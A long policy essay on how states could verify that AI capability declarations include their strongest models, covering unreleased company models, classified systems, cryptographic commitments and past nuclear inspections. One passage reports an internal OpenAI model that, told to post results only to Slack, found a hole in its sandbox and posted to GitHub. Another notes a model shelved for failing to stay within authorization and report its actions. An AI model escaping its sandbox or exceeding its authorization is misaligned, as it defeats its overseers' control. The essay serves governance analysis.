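# Showing that the AI models a state declares are its most capable systems

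## What it means for a declaration to cover a state's best AI systems

In a capability declaration, one state tells another how well its best AI models score on agreed tests. Rival governments might exchange such declarations for the same reason that earlier rivals exchanged figures on missiles. Each side plans against what it believes the other has, and overestimating or underestimating that can be harmful. However, a state could report truthfully on every model it lists and still leave out its strongest one.

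A declaration can understate a state's AI capabilities without any intent to deceive. Suppose Washington had sent Beijing a declaration in August 2026 that covered only released models. The highest-scoring entry would have been Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests. OpenAI was by then already working on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September and which Epoch scored at 167. Epoch puts recent progress at the frontier (the most capable models that exist at a given date, released or not) at about 14 points a year, so a five-point gap represents a little over four months of progress. The gap in August may have been smaller or larger, since developers keep changing a model until release. Every figure in the declaration would have been true, but a reader in Beijing would have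 placed American AI some months behind where it was. Washington would face the same problem with any list from China.

A declaration is correct if what it says about the listed items is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. Nuclear inspectors apply the same two terms to states' declarations about their nuclear material. The imagined August declaration is correct, but whether it is complete depends on its scope. It is complete as a list of released models, but as a list of the best American models it lacks the most important entry. A declaration about the frontier therefore has to include every unreleased model, meaning one that its developer has trained but not made available to the public. Some of these are already in internal deployment, meaning that they are in use inside the organisation that built them.

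Correctness and completeness require different evidence. The rival state, or a body that both sides trust, can check correctness by running the agreed tests on a listed model and comparing the scores. Testing listed models cannot show that the list is complete, because that requires showing that the state has no other model that should have been on it.

### A claim about a maximum

Completeness sounds as if it required an inventory of every model in the country, which would be hopeless. The claim that a rival cares about is much narrower. A state need not list every model. It has to show that no unlisted model beats the best listed one by more than an agreed margin before a stated date. Write L for the set of listed models, U for the set of unlisted models that anyone under the state's jurisdiction holds before the date T, s for the score on the agreed tests and δ for the margin. The claim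 is then:

max s(U) ≤ max s(L) + δ

The left side is the score of the best unlisted model, and the right side is the score of the best listed model plus the margin, δ. In the August example, the inequality is 167 ≤ 162 + δ, which holds only if the two states have agreed on a margin of at least five points.

At Epoch's rate of progress, a margin of three points is equivalent to about two and a half months, and seven points to half a year. A tighter margin gives more reassurance but takes more evidence to support. The margin should be no smaller than the scatter in the scores, or an honest state would be in breach when a model scored two points higher on one day than on another. The declaration also needs a date, T, to distinguish an omission from ordinary progress. If states made declarations every six months, an honest state's best score would rise by about seven points between declarations,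 so a strong new model in month five would not be evidence that the earlier list was false.

Because the declaration only has to cover a state's most capable models, the state may leave any number of weaker ones off the list, including secret ones. This should make a declaration easier for security services to accept. But a single omission can make the declaration worthless if the missing model is the most capable one. If a state declares 990 of its 1,000 missiles, its rival's estimate is wrong by one per cent, and the rival would probably plan much as before. Leaving ten of 1,000 models off the list may have no effect on the rival's estimate of the state's best AI, or may make it worthless, depending on which ten are missing.

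The state doing the checking can verify a declaration without finding a hidden model. It only has to show that the other state lacked the means to produce or hold one that strong. An upper bound on what the other state could have built is enough, provided the bound is below the right side of the inequality.

A single index averages over many skills, so a model trained mainly to break into computer networks might score well below the best listed model on the index but far above it on a test of intrusion. If the two states care about intrusion, the inequality has to hold on that test as well as on the index. In practice, they need a separate inequality, with its own margin, for each ability they have decided to worry about.

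### Why models are harder to list than missiles

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. Anyone with access can copy the file, and the copy works as well as the original wherever there are enough chips to run it. A missile, by contrast, is in one place at a time, making another takes a factory, and moving it takes a vehicle that a satellite may photograph. Because a model is so easy to copy, it is pointless to count the copies or search for a single location. This is one reason to frame the claim around the best score, which does not change with the number of copies.

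It is also unclear what should count as one model. Developers save versions at intervals during a training run, and afterward they usually train separate copies for different purposes, such as refusing dangerous requests, writing software or running cheaply. A single run can therefore produce dozens of files with different scores. A state could list the run, offer the cautious public version for testing and withhold a more capable one. If the rule only required states to declare "models", the state's lawyers could argue that it had omitted nothing because the model was on the list. A workable rule would have to require the highest-scoring version descended from each run, and the other side would then need some way to learn which versions exist.

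The last difficulty would remain even if both states agreed on the file. A missile's design roughly fixes its range, but a model's performance depends on the tools it can use, the wording and structure of its instructions (prompting) and how long it may run. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts, the attempts are independent and a program can recognise a right answer, then twenty attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). They use the same file and twenty times as much computing. A state that reports only the 5 per cent figure describes single attempts accurately but understates what it can do with the model.

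The score s in the inequality therefore depends on the test conditions, so the parties need to agree on which tools a model may use, how many attempts it gets, and how much computing it may use per question. Each side should report its best result within those limits. A state with many chips will still get more out of a given model than a state with few, and scores measured under the same modest computing limit will not reflect this advantage.

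### Declared and undeclared uses of compute

If the files are so hard to track, it makes sense to look at the compute that produces them. Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The word also refers to the chips themselves. Training makes or changes a model, inference runs a finished one, and both use compute. States and companies own chips of many makes, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Ten thousand chips half as fast as an H100 count as 5,000. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in a number format common in training. Two thousand H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of that speed would do about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

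*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the checking of an AI agreement into two halves. The first is verifying declared uses of compute, meaning those the state has reported itself. Inspectors would check that the models and their outputs were produced in the way the state claims, and then that the models have the properties claimed for them, such as particular test results. The second half is ruling out undeclared uses. Inspectors would check that the known data centres did no work beyond what the state reported, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

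The first half corresponds roughly to correctness and the second to completeness, but the two overlap. Suppose a state declares a large training run, reports its size honestly, and submits for testing a version saved two-thirds of the way through. The state has then accounted for all its compute without declaring its best model. The check on how declared models came about would catch this, so part of the case for completeness rests on the declared half. Hidden compute, in turn, doesn't always mean a better hidden model. A hidden data centre violates the reporting rules, but the state may have used it all year for weather forecasts, or to train a model that turned out worse than the listed one. Relating missing compute to the inequality therefore requires an estimate of how strong a model that compute could have built.

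Baker and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in general terms. They note that even a robust check on a technical rule, such as a cap on the operations used in training, leaves open whether the rule serves its purpose. They also consider only large-scale uses of compute, meaning thousands of chips for multiple months. Training a declared model for a few more weeks on a few hundred chips would fall below that threshold, as would stealing another country's model, which takes almost no compute. Both are plausible, so an assurance based only on large-scale compute would have to allow for them in the margin δ.

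Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. The other three use people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The paper argues that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. This argument is based on the design of the layers and supported by a literature review and 18 expert interviews. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and no state has tried the full set of layers against a determined cheat. The authors acknowledge that evading the hardware layers will probably remain possible until research progresses substantially. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear and depends on factors such as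 how many accomplices a violation takes and how loyal they are. Two states that wanted assurance soon would therefore have to begin with the layers that rely on people, although the evidence from these is the hardest to quantify.

### Where the United States and China stand

No two states appear to have exchanged capability declarations so far. The United States and China are the obvious candidates. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026 ended with agreement on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes what each government published. The wording is nearly the same, except that the American text calls AI "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions telling the other government what one's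 own models can do.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, came somewhat closer in a speech in New York in the second week of November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), based on reporting by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, gives the same point in Chinese. Exchanging testing practices would be useful groundwork, because the inequality needs a score that both sides compute the same way. But neither government would learn the other's scores or anything about models the other had kept back.

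The Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網) gave the date of the next round as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the date, and it is unclear whether the delegations met or, if so, what they agreed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A capability declaration would go much further, requiring written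 figures on systems that both governments regard as a source of advantage and some means of checking those figures.

The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* have modest expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, although he saw some value in the dialogue for building confidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that before either government can use the incident channel to warn the other, it needs a domestic system that requires its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments must then agree on a threshold for passing the news on. Much the same would apply to a declaration. In August 2026, the best released American model belonged to one company and the stronger unreleased model to its competitor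 OpenAI, and Washington could have declared the stronger model only if OpenAI had told it what the model could do.

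## Which AI systems could be left off, and why

OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra before its release was typical of 2026, when the company repeatedly mentioned unreleased models, mostly to announce results in mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems in February. In May, the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results in August from a version of Astra that only the company could use. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI said in September that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about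 fluid flow that had been open for nearly 90 years.

These announcements don't make clear how many models OpenAI had, because some may describe the same model at different stages of training. A reader in Beijing would have learned that OpenAI had a model stronger than its public ones, but not how that model would score on tests both governments had agreed on.

### Unreleased company models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a model. OpenAI had designed the model behind the May result to work alone for very long periods, and had put it into limited, monitored use inside the company. The model kept trying where earlier ones had given up. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a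 site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the software barrier around it and then posted its results on GitHub. After incidents like this one, OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that could pause a session, then restored limited access.

One of OpenAI's strongest models was in storage while access to it was suspended. If a declaration only had to cover models in use, the United States could have left this one off during the suspension, even though OpenAI was able to switch it back on at short notice. The rule should therefore cover every existing model, whether or not it is in use.

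A state could also leave off models that a company decided not to sell. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.1 was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Shelving a model does not delete its weights, and a model with these failings can still be very good at mathematics or at breaking into networks.

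On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model, or possibly a later version of the same one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts formed 372 families of related results. It also reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version by then.

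A rival's mathematicians can check such proofs without access to the model, so the proofs are unusually good evidence about a system that outsiders cannot test. However, they only set a lower bound on what the model can do, and a capability declaration needs an upper bound. It is also unclear how much help the model had, because OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Engadget also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat the claim that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others can run the model.

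Anthropic was more open about Claude Mythos Preview, to which it restricted access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that the company published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant leap in cyber capabilities before release. It also said that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development. Restricted models are hard to classify in a declaration because they are neither fully released nor fully internal. A rival government can usually run the agreed tests itself on a public model, but not on one that the developer supplies only to approved organisations. The simplest solution is to treat a model as unreleased if the rival government cannot test it.

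There is one rough estimate of how far ahead the unreleased models are, in Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It uses a chart by the research organisation METR that compares Anthropic's internal and public models. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index called AECI, or 4.5 and 5.4 in variants of the calculation. If these points are about the same size as Epoch's, the lead was roughly four months, much like the gap between Fable 5 and Astra in August. The estimate is one person's reading of a chart that covers only one company. It may understate the lead, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a smaller team would have had it earlier.

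Other reports suggest a larger gap. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises her report as saying that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and that an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. "Far more capable" could mean five points or twenty, and people alarmed about a model may describe it in strong terms. But even at the lower estimate, a list of released models would usually fail as a list of the best ones if the margin were three points. If the margin were wide enough to absorb the gap, the declaration would be about four months out of date when it arrived.

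Companies have good reasons to keep their best models to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explained the main one before most of these cases occurred. A model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, because it helps build the next model and so extends the developer's lead. The paper therefore expected companies to release less. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a company may fear theft, may not want to spur on competitors, or may want to avoid being shut down or nationalised. It also gives reasons for openness. Investors want to see users and revenue, employees talk, and large data centres are hard to hide. Partly for these reasons, the essay calls a fully secret burst of progress somewhat unlikely. It also says that companies rarely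 had internal models much better than their public ones, a claim that is harder to maintain after 2026.

In public, the companies have mostly cited safety as their reason for holding models back. Business Today reports that Anthropic may hold back a release even at a commercial cost. This may well be sincere, but the essay mentions in a footnote that a company could also use such an explanation as cover, claiming that its model cheats on tests and needs more work before release. A foreign government would struggle to tell whether the explanation was sincere, but the model belongs on the declared list either way.

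Some proposals would narrow the gap by law. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor, which would remove much of the incentive to keep a model private. Amodei's proposal would allow the model to stay private, but to enforce it a regulator would have to record which models exist and when their training ended, which would give the government much of the information it needs for a declaration.

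All of these examples are American, and outsiders know about them because companies announced them or employees spoke to reporters. Chinese developers also need time to test a model between training and release, and they have the same reasons to use it in the meantime. Alibaba, for instance, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it as available to customers only through Alibaba's interface. Alibaba must have had the model, or something close to it, for some time before the launch. If it was better than anything else in China, a Chinese declaration at the start of November should have included it. Some Chinese developers publish the weights of their released models, so outsiders can easily check those models' scores, but they learn little about what else the developers have. Washington cannot infer that a company has no unreleased models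 just because it never talks about them.

### What governments know about their own companies' models

The US government might not know about every AI model its own companies have built. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a new federal programme for testing models, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role. Participation is voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined. The NSA wants access to all models, so it presumably does not have it yet. In June, a presidential memo had directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). Such relationships may give the agencies a lot of information, but they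 do not oblige a company to report every model.

Some laws create duties. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat models that a company uses only internally. The first three rows of the table below follow its analysis. The last row covers China's main rules on generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

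| Rules | What a developer reports about a purely internal model | What the government still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The underlying test results and a way to check the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | Similar quarterly summaries; incidents within 72 hours | The same, although developers must also register |
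| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A high-level description of the company's safety process; serious incidents | Detailed model reports, due only when a model goes on the market |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Nothing under these rules | Any record of the model |

California's law comes closest to what a declaration needs. But it focuses on catastrophic risk, and a company could assess that risk honestly without giving the regulator a list of its models or their scores. Companies also send the summaries to a state office, and the law allows California to share them with the federal government but does not require it. State officials could therefore know more about an unreleased model than the federal government, which has to declare it.

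Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, each of which would weaken a declaration that relied on these laws. The first is in which systems the laws cover. Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word, so a company could argue that a few researchers using a model for mathematics is not extensive use. In the EU, the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper think this should include most internal deployments, though they note that key boundaries are still untested.

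The second gap is timing. A company might assess a model in January, train it a little more every day in February, and have a considerably stronger model by March. If it decides that no single change was significant, it need not disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. At Epoch's rate, the frontier moves about 3.5 points in a quarter, so a government relying on these summaries could underestimate the frontier by more than a three-point margin even if every company complied.

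The third gap is that regulators often cannot demand information about a model until they know that the law covers it, but they need that information to find out whether it does. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, has this problem. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is more than any declaration would need. However, the department would have to know whom to ask, and it would have little reason to ask about a model that never leaves the company. New York's register helps by identifying developers, but it does not identify their internal models.

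Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could instead report, among other things, a model's capability scores on a few public tests, how the internal model is related to the public ones, and the share of internal computing that goes to internal models. Companies would report scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and could send the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. A government that received such reports could fill in most of a declaration from them. The paper is a proposal from a research workshop, and it notes that this kind of reporting has no standard procedure at present. It also warns that some of the tests may be close to saturation, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them.

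Because of these gaps, a missing model does not necessarily mean that a government lied. Suppose Beijing learns that an American company had a much stronger model than any on Washington's list. Beijing underestimated American AI by the same amount whether Washington hid the model or never knew about it, but the right response differs. If Washington hid it, Beijing has reason to doubt the rest of the list. If the company never told Washington, a domestic reporting law might prevent a repeat.

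A government can easily claim that it didn't know about a model, and if it would rather not declare one, it can avoid asking. An agreement could reduce this problem by making each state responsible for every model under its jurisdiction, whoever holds it. Before each declaration, the state would have to ask its developers in writing for their highest-scoring models, with penalties for false answers, and then give its rival a list of the companies it had asked. The rival probably already knows the names of most large developers, so it would notice if one were missing. Beijing has considerable power over Chinese companies and could collect such answers quickly if it wanted to. But in either country, a company that expected trouble from an honest answer might understate its progress.

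### Classified models

A state is much more likely to leave out military and intelligence systems deliberately. Some of these systems are versions of commercial models. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for American national security agencies, and said that they refuse less often when working with classified material. Such a version may be no more intelligent than the commercial model, but it could still score higher on a test where the commercial model tends to refuse.

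The clearest public evidence on the hardware is of a chip shortage. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a classified request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, an Italian summary of the story, explains that the agencies had trouble testing or using the newest commercial models on classified networks. These networks are not connected to the public internet, so the agencies cannot use a company's ordinary data centres. They need their own Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, along with enough power and liquid cooling. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, Anthropic's Mythos was supposedly the NSA's only short-term solution because it also runs on older chips.

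Congress still had to agree to the $9 billion package for AI chips, according to The Decoder, although OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes it as approved. Key4biz adds that even with immediate approval, cloud providers would need a long time to build suitable classified facilities.

If this account is right, American intelligence agencies were struggling to run commercial models in the spring of 2026, so it is unlikely that they had trained something better themselves. The best American model was probably at a company. Beijing might not be fully reassured, because officials who want $9 billion have an incentive to emphasise shortages, and the purchase is meant to relieve those shortages. The agencies reportedly want the chips for running models, but the same chips can also train them.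 If a third of the money went to chips at $40,000 each, it would buy 75,000. Even if these were no faster than H100s, they could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at 40 per cent of full speed, which is above California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for a frontier model.

Commercial cloud companies are moving into classified facilities as well. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would run its cloud with the defence contractor Leidos inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence work. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to be allowed into these data centres, so they would be among the best places for a state to keep a strong model that it had left off its list.

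Less is public about China's military AI. The People's Liberation Army publishes some of its purchase notices, and researchers at Georgetown University have used them to study what AI it buys and from whom. The notices can show that a military unit wanted a language model for a certain purpose, but not how capable the resulting system is, and the most sensitive purchases presumably aren't published. It would be unwise for the United States to treat these notices as a full list of Chinese military models, or for China to treat the $9 billion request as a full account of American ones.

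Domestic AI law does not help much in finding a government's secret models. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry could have a frontier model that appears in no EU AI records. The state laws in California and New York are written for companies, and China's rules are written for services offered to the public. Somebody in the government knows about the model, but the officials who prepare the declaration may not be cleared to know about it. A foreign ministry could sign a false declaration in good faith because an intelligence service had not told it about the model. The agreement would need to require a signature from someone with access to all of a state's classified programmes, probably the head of government or a very small office that reports to them.

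### Stronger versions of a declared model

The easiest way to submit a weak version of a listed model is to leave the safeguards on. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters that block such requests. Kwon and Casper note that developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for internal research. Suppose a test contains 100 computer intrusion tasks. The public version refuses 70 of them and solves 20 of the other 30. If the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, a version without refusals would solve about 67. The reported score of 20 would be accurate, but it would mostly measure how often the model refuses.

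Developers already restrict some versions of their models to approved customers. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it. OpenAI offers a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of these were previously unknown. If Washington declared only the general-purpose version of a model, Beijing could badly underestimate US cyber capabilities.

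The gap between a checkpoint (a version saved during training) and the finished model may also be large. Business Standard reports OpenAI's claim that an internal model resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems in less than a month of training. If models can improve that quickly, a checkpoint from a few weeks earlier could be much weaker than the current one. Developers may also train a finished model further. After suspending its long-horizon model, OpenAI trained it to remember its instructions during long tasks, then put it back into use in 2026. The training was meant to make the model safer, but better memory over long tasks could easily raise its scores too.

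Better tools can also make a declared score out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Kwon and Casper report that the EU's Code of Practice treats access to additional tools and more inference compute as possible reasons to update a model report. Similarly, a state could update the score in a model's existing entry when the model gains new tools or more inference compute, and add a new entry only when training has changed the model itself.

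The state still has to decide which changed models need an entry, since a developer may produce a slightly different file every day. Given what the state claims in its declaration, a version needs its own entry if, without safeguards and under the agreed test conditions, it scores more than δ points above the best listed model on any agreed test. Each version has to be compared with the list rather than with the previous version, because small gains add up. Suppose that δ is three points and a developer makes six successive updates to the best listed model, each worth one point. If each update were compared only with the one before it, none would need an entry, and the state could end up with a model six points above its declaration. When the updates are compared with the list, the fourth needs an entry because it is four points above the best listed model.

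Under this rule, most versions would never appear in a declaration. Even a helpful-only version can be left off if it scores about the same as the public one on every test. The rule's weak point is that the rival cannot see the versions the state leaves off. To check those decisions, the rival would need access to the developer's training records, which it would be unlikely to get for a classified model.

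### Recording a classified model without exposing it

States will not want to hand over details of their most secret systems, but they might agree to record those details in a form that the rival cannot read until later. They can do this with a cryptographic commitment, a short published code that lets the rival detect any later change to the secret record.

To make one, the state writes a record m of the classified model. The record could include the date, the model's test scores, the test conditions, the compute used in training and a digital fingerprint of the model file. The state then picks a long random number r and puts both through a standard mathematical function, H, to get the commitment:

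c = H(r, m)

With the widely used function SHA-256, c is 64 characters long however large the record is. The state gives c to its rival on the date of the declaration and keeps r and m secret. To open the commitment, perhaps two years later, the state hands over r and m. The rival then runs the function on them and checks that the result is c.

The random number prevents guessing. If the record contained only a score between 150 and 180, to one decimal place, the rival could compute the code for each of the 301 possible scores and see which one matched. A long random number creates too many possibilities to try. The function also prevents the state from substituting a different record later. With the best known general method, preparing two different records with the same code would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten billion years at 10²¹ attempts a second.

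An opened commitment therefore shows that the state wrote this record by the date it handed over the code. It does not show that the record is true, because a state can also commit to a false score. The fingerprint makes lying riskier, because the rival or a trusted third party can later ask for the model file, check that it matches the fingerprint and run the tests again. This only works if the state keeps the file and agrees to let someone test it. Even then, the test may come too late to be much use. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves 28 points in two years, and by then any military advantage from the model may be gone.

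States could get some information earlier with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A state could use one to prove that the score in its sealed record is no more than δ points above the best listed model's score, which is what the rival wants to know. However, the proof covers only the recorded number, so the rival would still have to trust that somebody ran the test properly and recorded the right score.

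A state might also misuse the procedure by submitting 50 commitments to different records and later opening only the one that suits it. The agreement should therefore require states to open every commitment by a fixed date. A jump in the number of commitments, say from two to six, could also suggest that a state's classified programme is growing. Both states could avoid revealing this by always submitting the same number, such as ten, and filling the unused ones with records marked "empty".

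A simpler option is for the state to disclose on the list only that a classified model exists. This requires no cryptography and might be easier for a government to accept. The rival would at least know that the listed scores may not be the state's best. But it would have no upper bound on the classified model's score, and a cautious rival might plan against a model much stronger than the real one. The state could add a rough limit, such as "no more than five points above the best listed model". The rival could not check this at the time, although a false statement would embarrass the state if it came out.

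A state could also use bare entries as cover for secret models. It could write "one classified model" in every declaration, whether or not it had one. If a rival later discovered a secret model, the state could claim that this was the one it had meant. Combining the entry with a commitment would make this much harder, because the state would have to produce a record from the right date that described the discovered model. The fingerprint alone might not be enough to identify the model, since changing a single number in the model file produces a completely different fingerprint. The record should therefore also describe how and when the state trained the model, so that investigators can recognise a closely related one.

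None of this forces a state to record every model. If Washington committed to records of nine classified models and left out a tenth, the nine records could all be accurate and their commitments could all open correctly. Beijing would have no reason to suspect anything unless it learned of the tenth model in some other way. It could then ask Washington to open its commitments, and Washington could not add the missing record after the fact.

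## How inspectors tested earlier arms declarations for missing items

In at least five cases, a state declared its weapons work or materials to other states or an international body, and someone later tried to check whether the declaration was complete. Four of the declarations left out something important, while South Africa's appears to have been complete. The cases show what kind of evidence exposed an omission and how long it took to appear, but not how often states cheat, because people mostly write about declarations that caused trouble.

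### What inspectors found in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and measured what Iraq had declared there. During this time, Iraq was also secretly working on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely enter.

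After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare everything connected with nuclear weapons. Iraq's reply that month listed no enrichment programme. At the end of June, inspectors acting on American intelligence went to a military site near Fallujah, where soldiers delayed them while loaded trucks drove away. The soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the trucks. The cargo included parts of calutrons, large machines that use magnets to separate isotopes, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes.

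The inspectors needed only about ten weeks, but they had unusual powers because Iraq had lost a war. In peacetime, they had missed the work for most of a decade. The July admission was also incomplete. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released many more documents and admitted to a crash plan to build a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, traces such failures to the older inspection system, which focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

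In North Korea, inspections of declared material were enough to reveal problems with the declaration. The country reported its nuclear material to the IAEA on 4 May 1992 and said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign, in 1990. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste from its separation, and by July the results no longer matched the declaration. The plutonium was inconsistent with both the stated history of the fuel and the waste.

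Inspectors can check a declaration like this against samples because chemists can work out when a batch of plutonium was separated. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. By 1992, about 9 per cent of the plutonium-241 in a batch separated in 1990 would have turned into americium, compared with about 13.5 per cent in a batch from 1989. By most accounts, the North Korean samples indicated several separation dates.

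Every campaign leaves waste behind, so the IAEA next asked to see two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that it suspected of holding more of it. Short visits in September 1992 showed that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other was a building under military control that appeared to have one storey but, according to later information, also had a level below ground. North Korea refused to let inspectors return to take samples, objecting that the site was military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its own measurements had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the information. This was a strong answer because a state can dismiss a rival's intelligence as hostile invention more easily than it can dismiss a contradiction in material it handed over itself.

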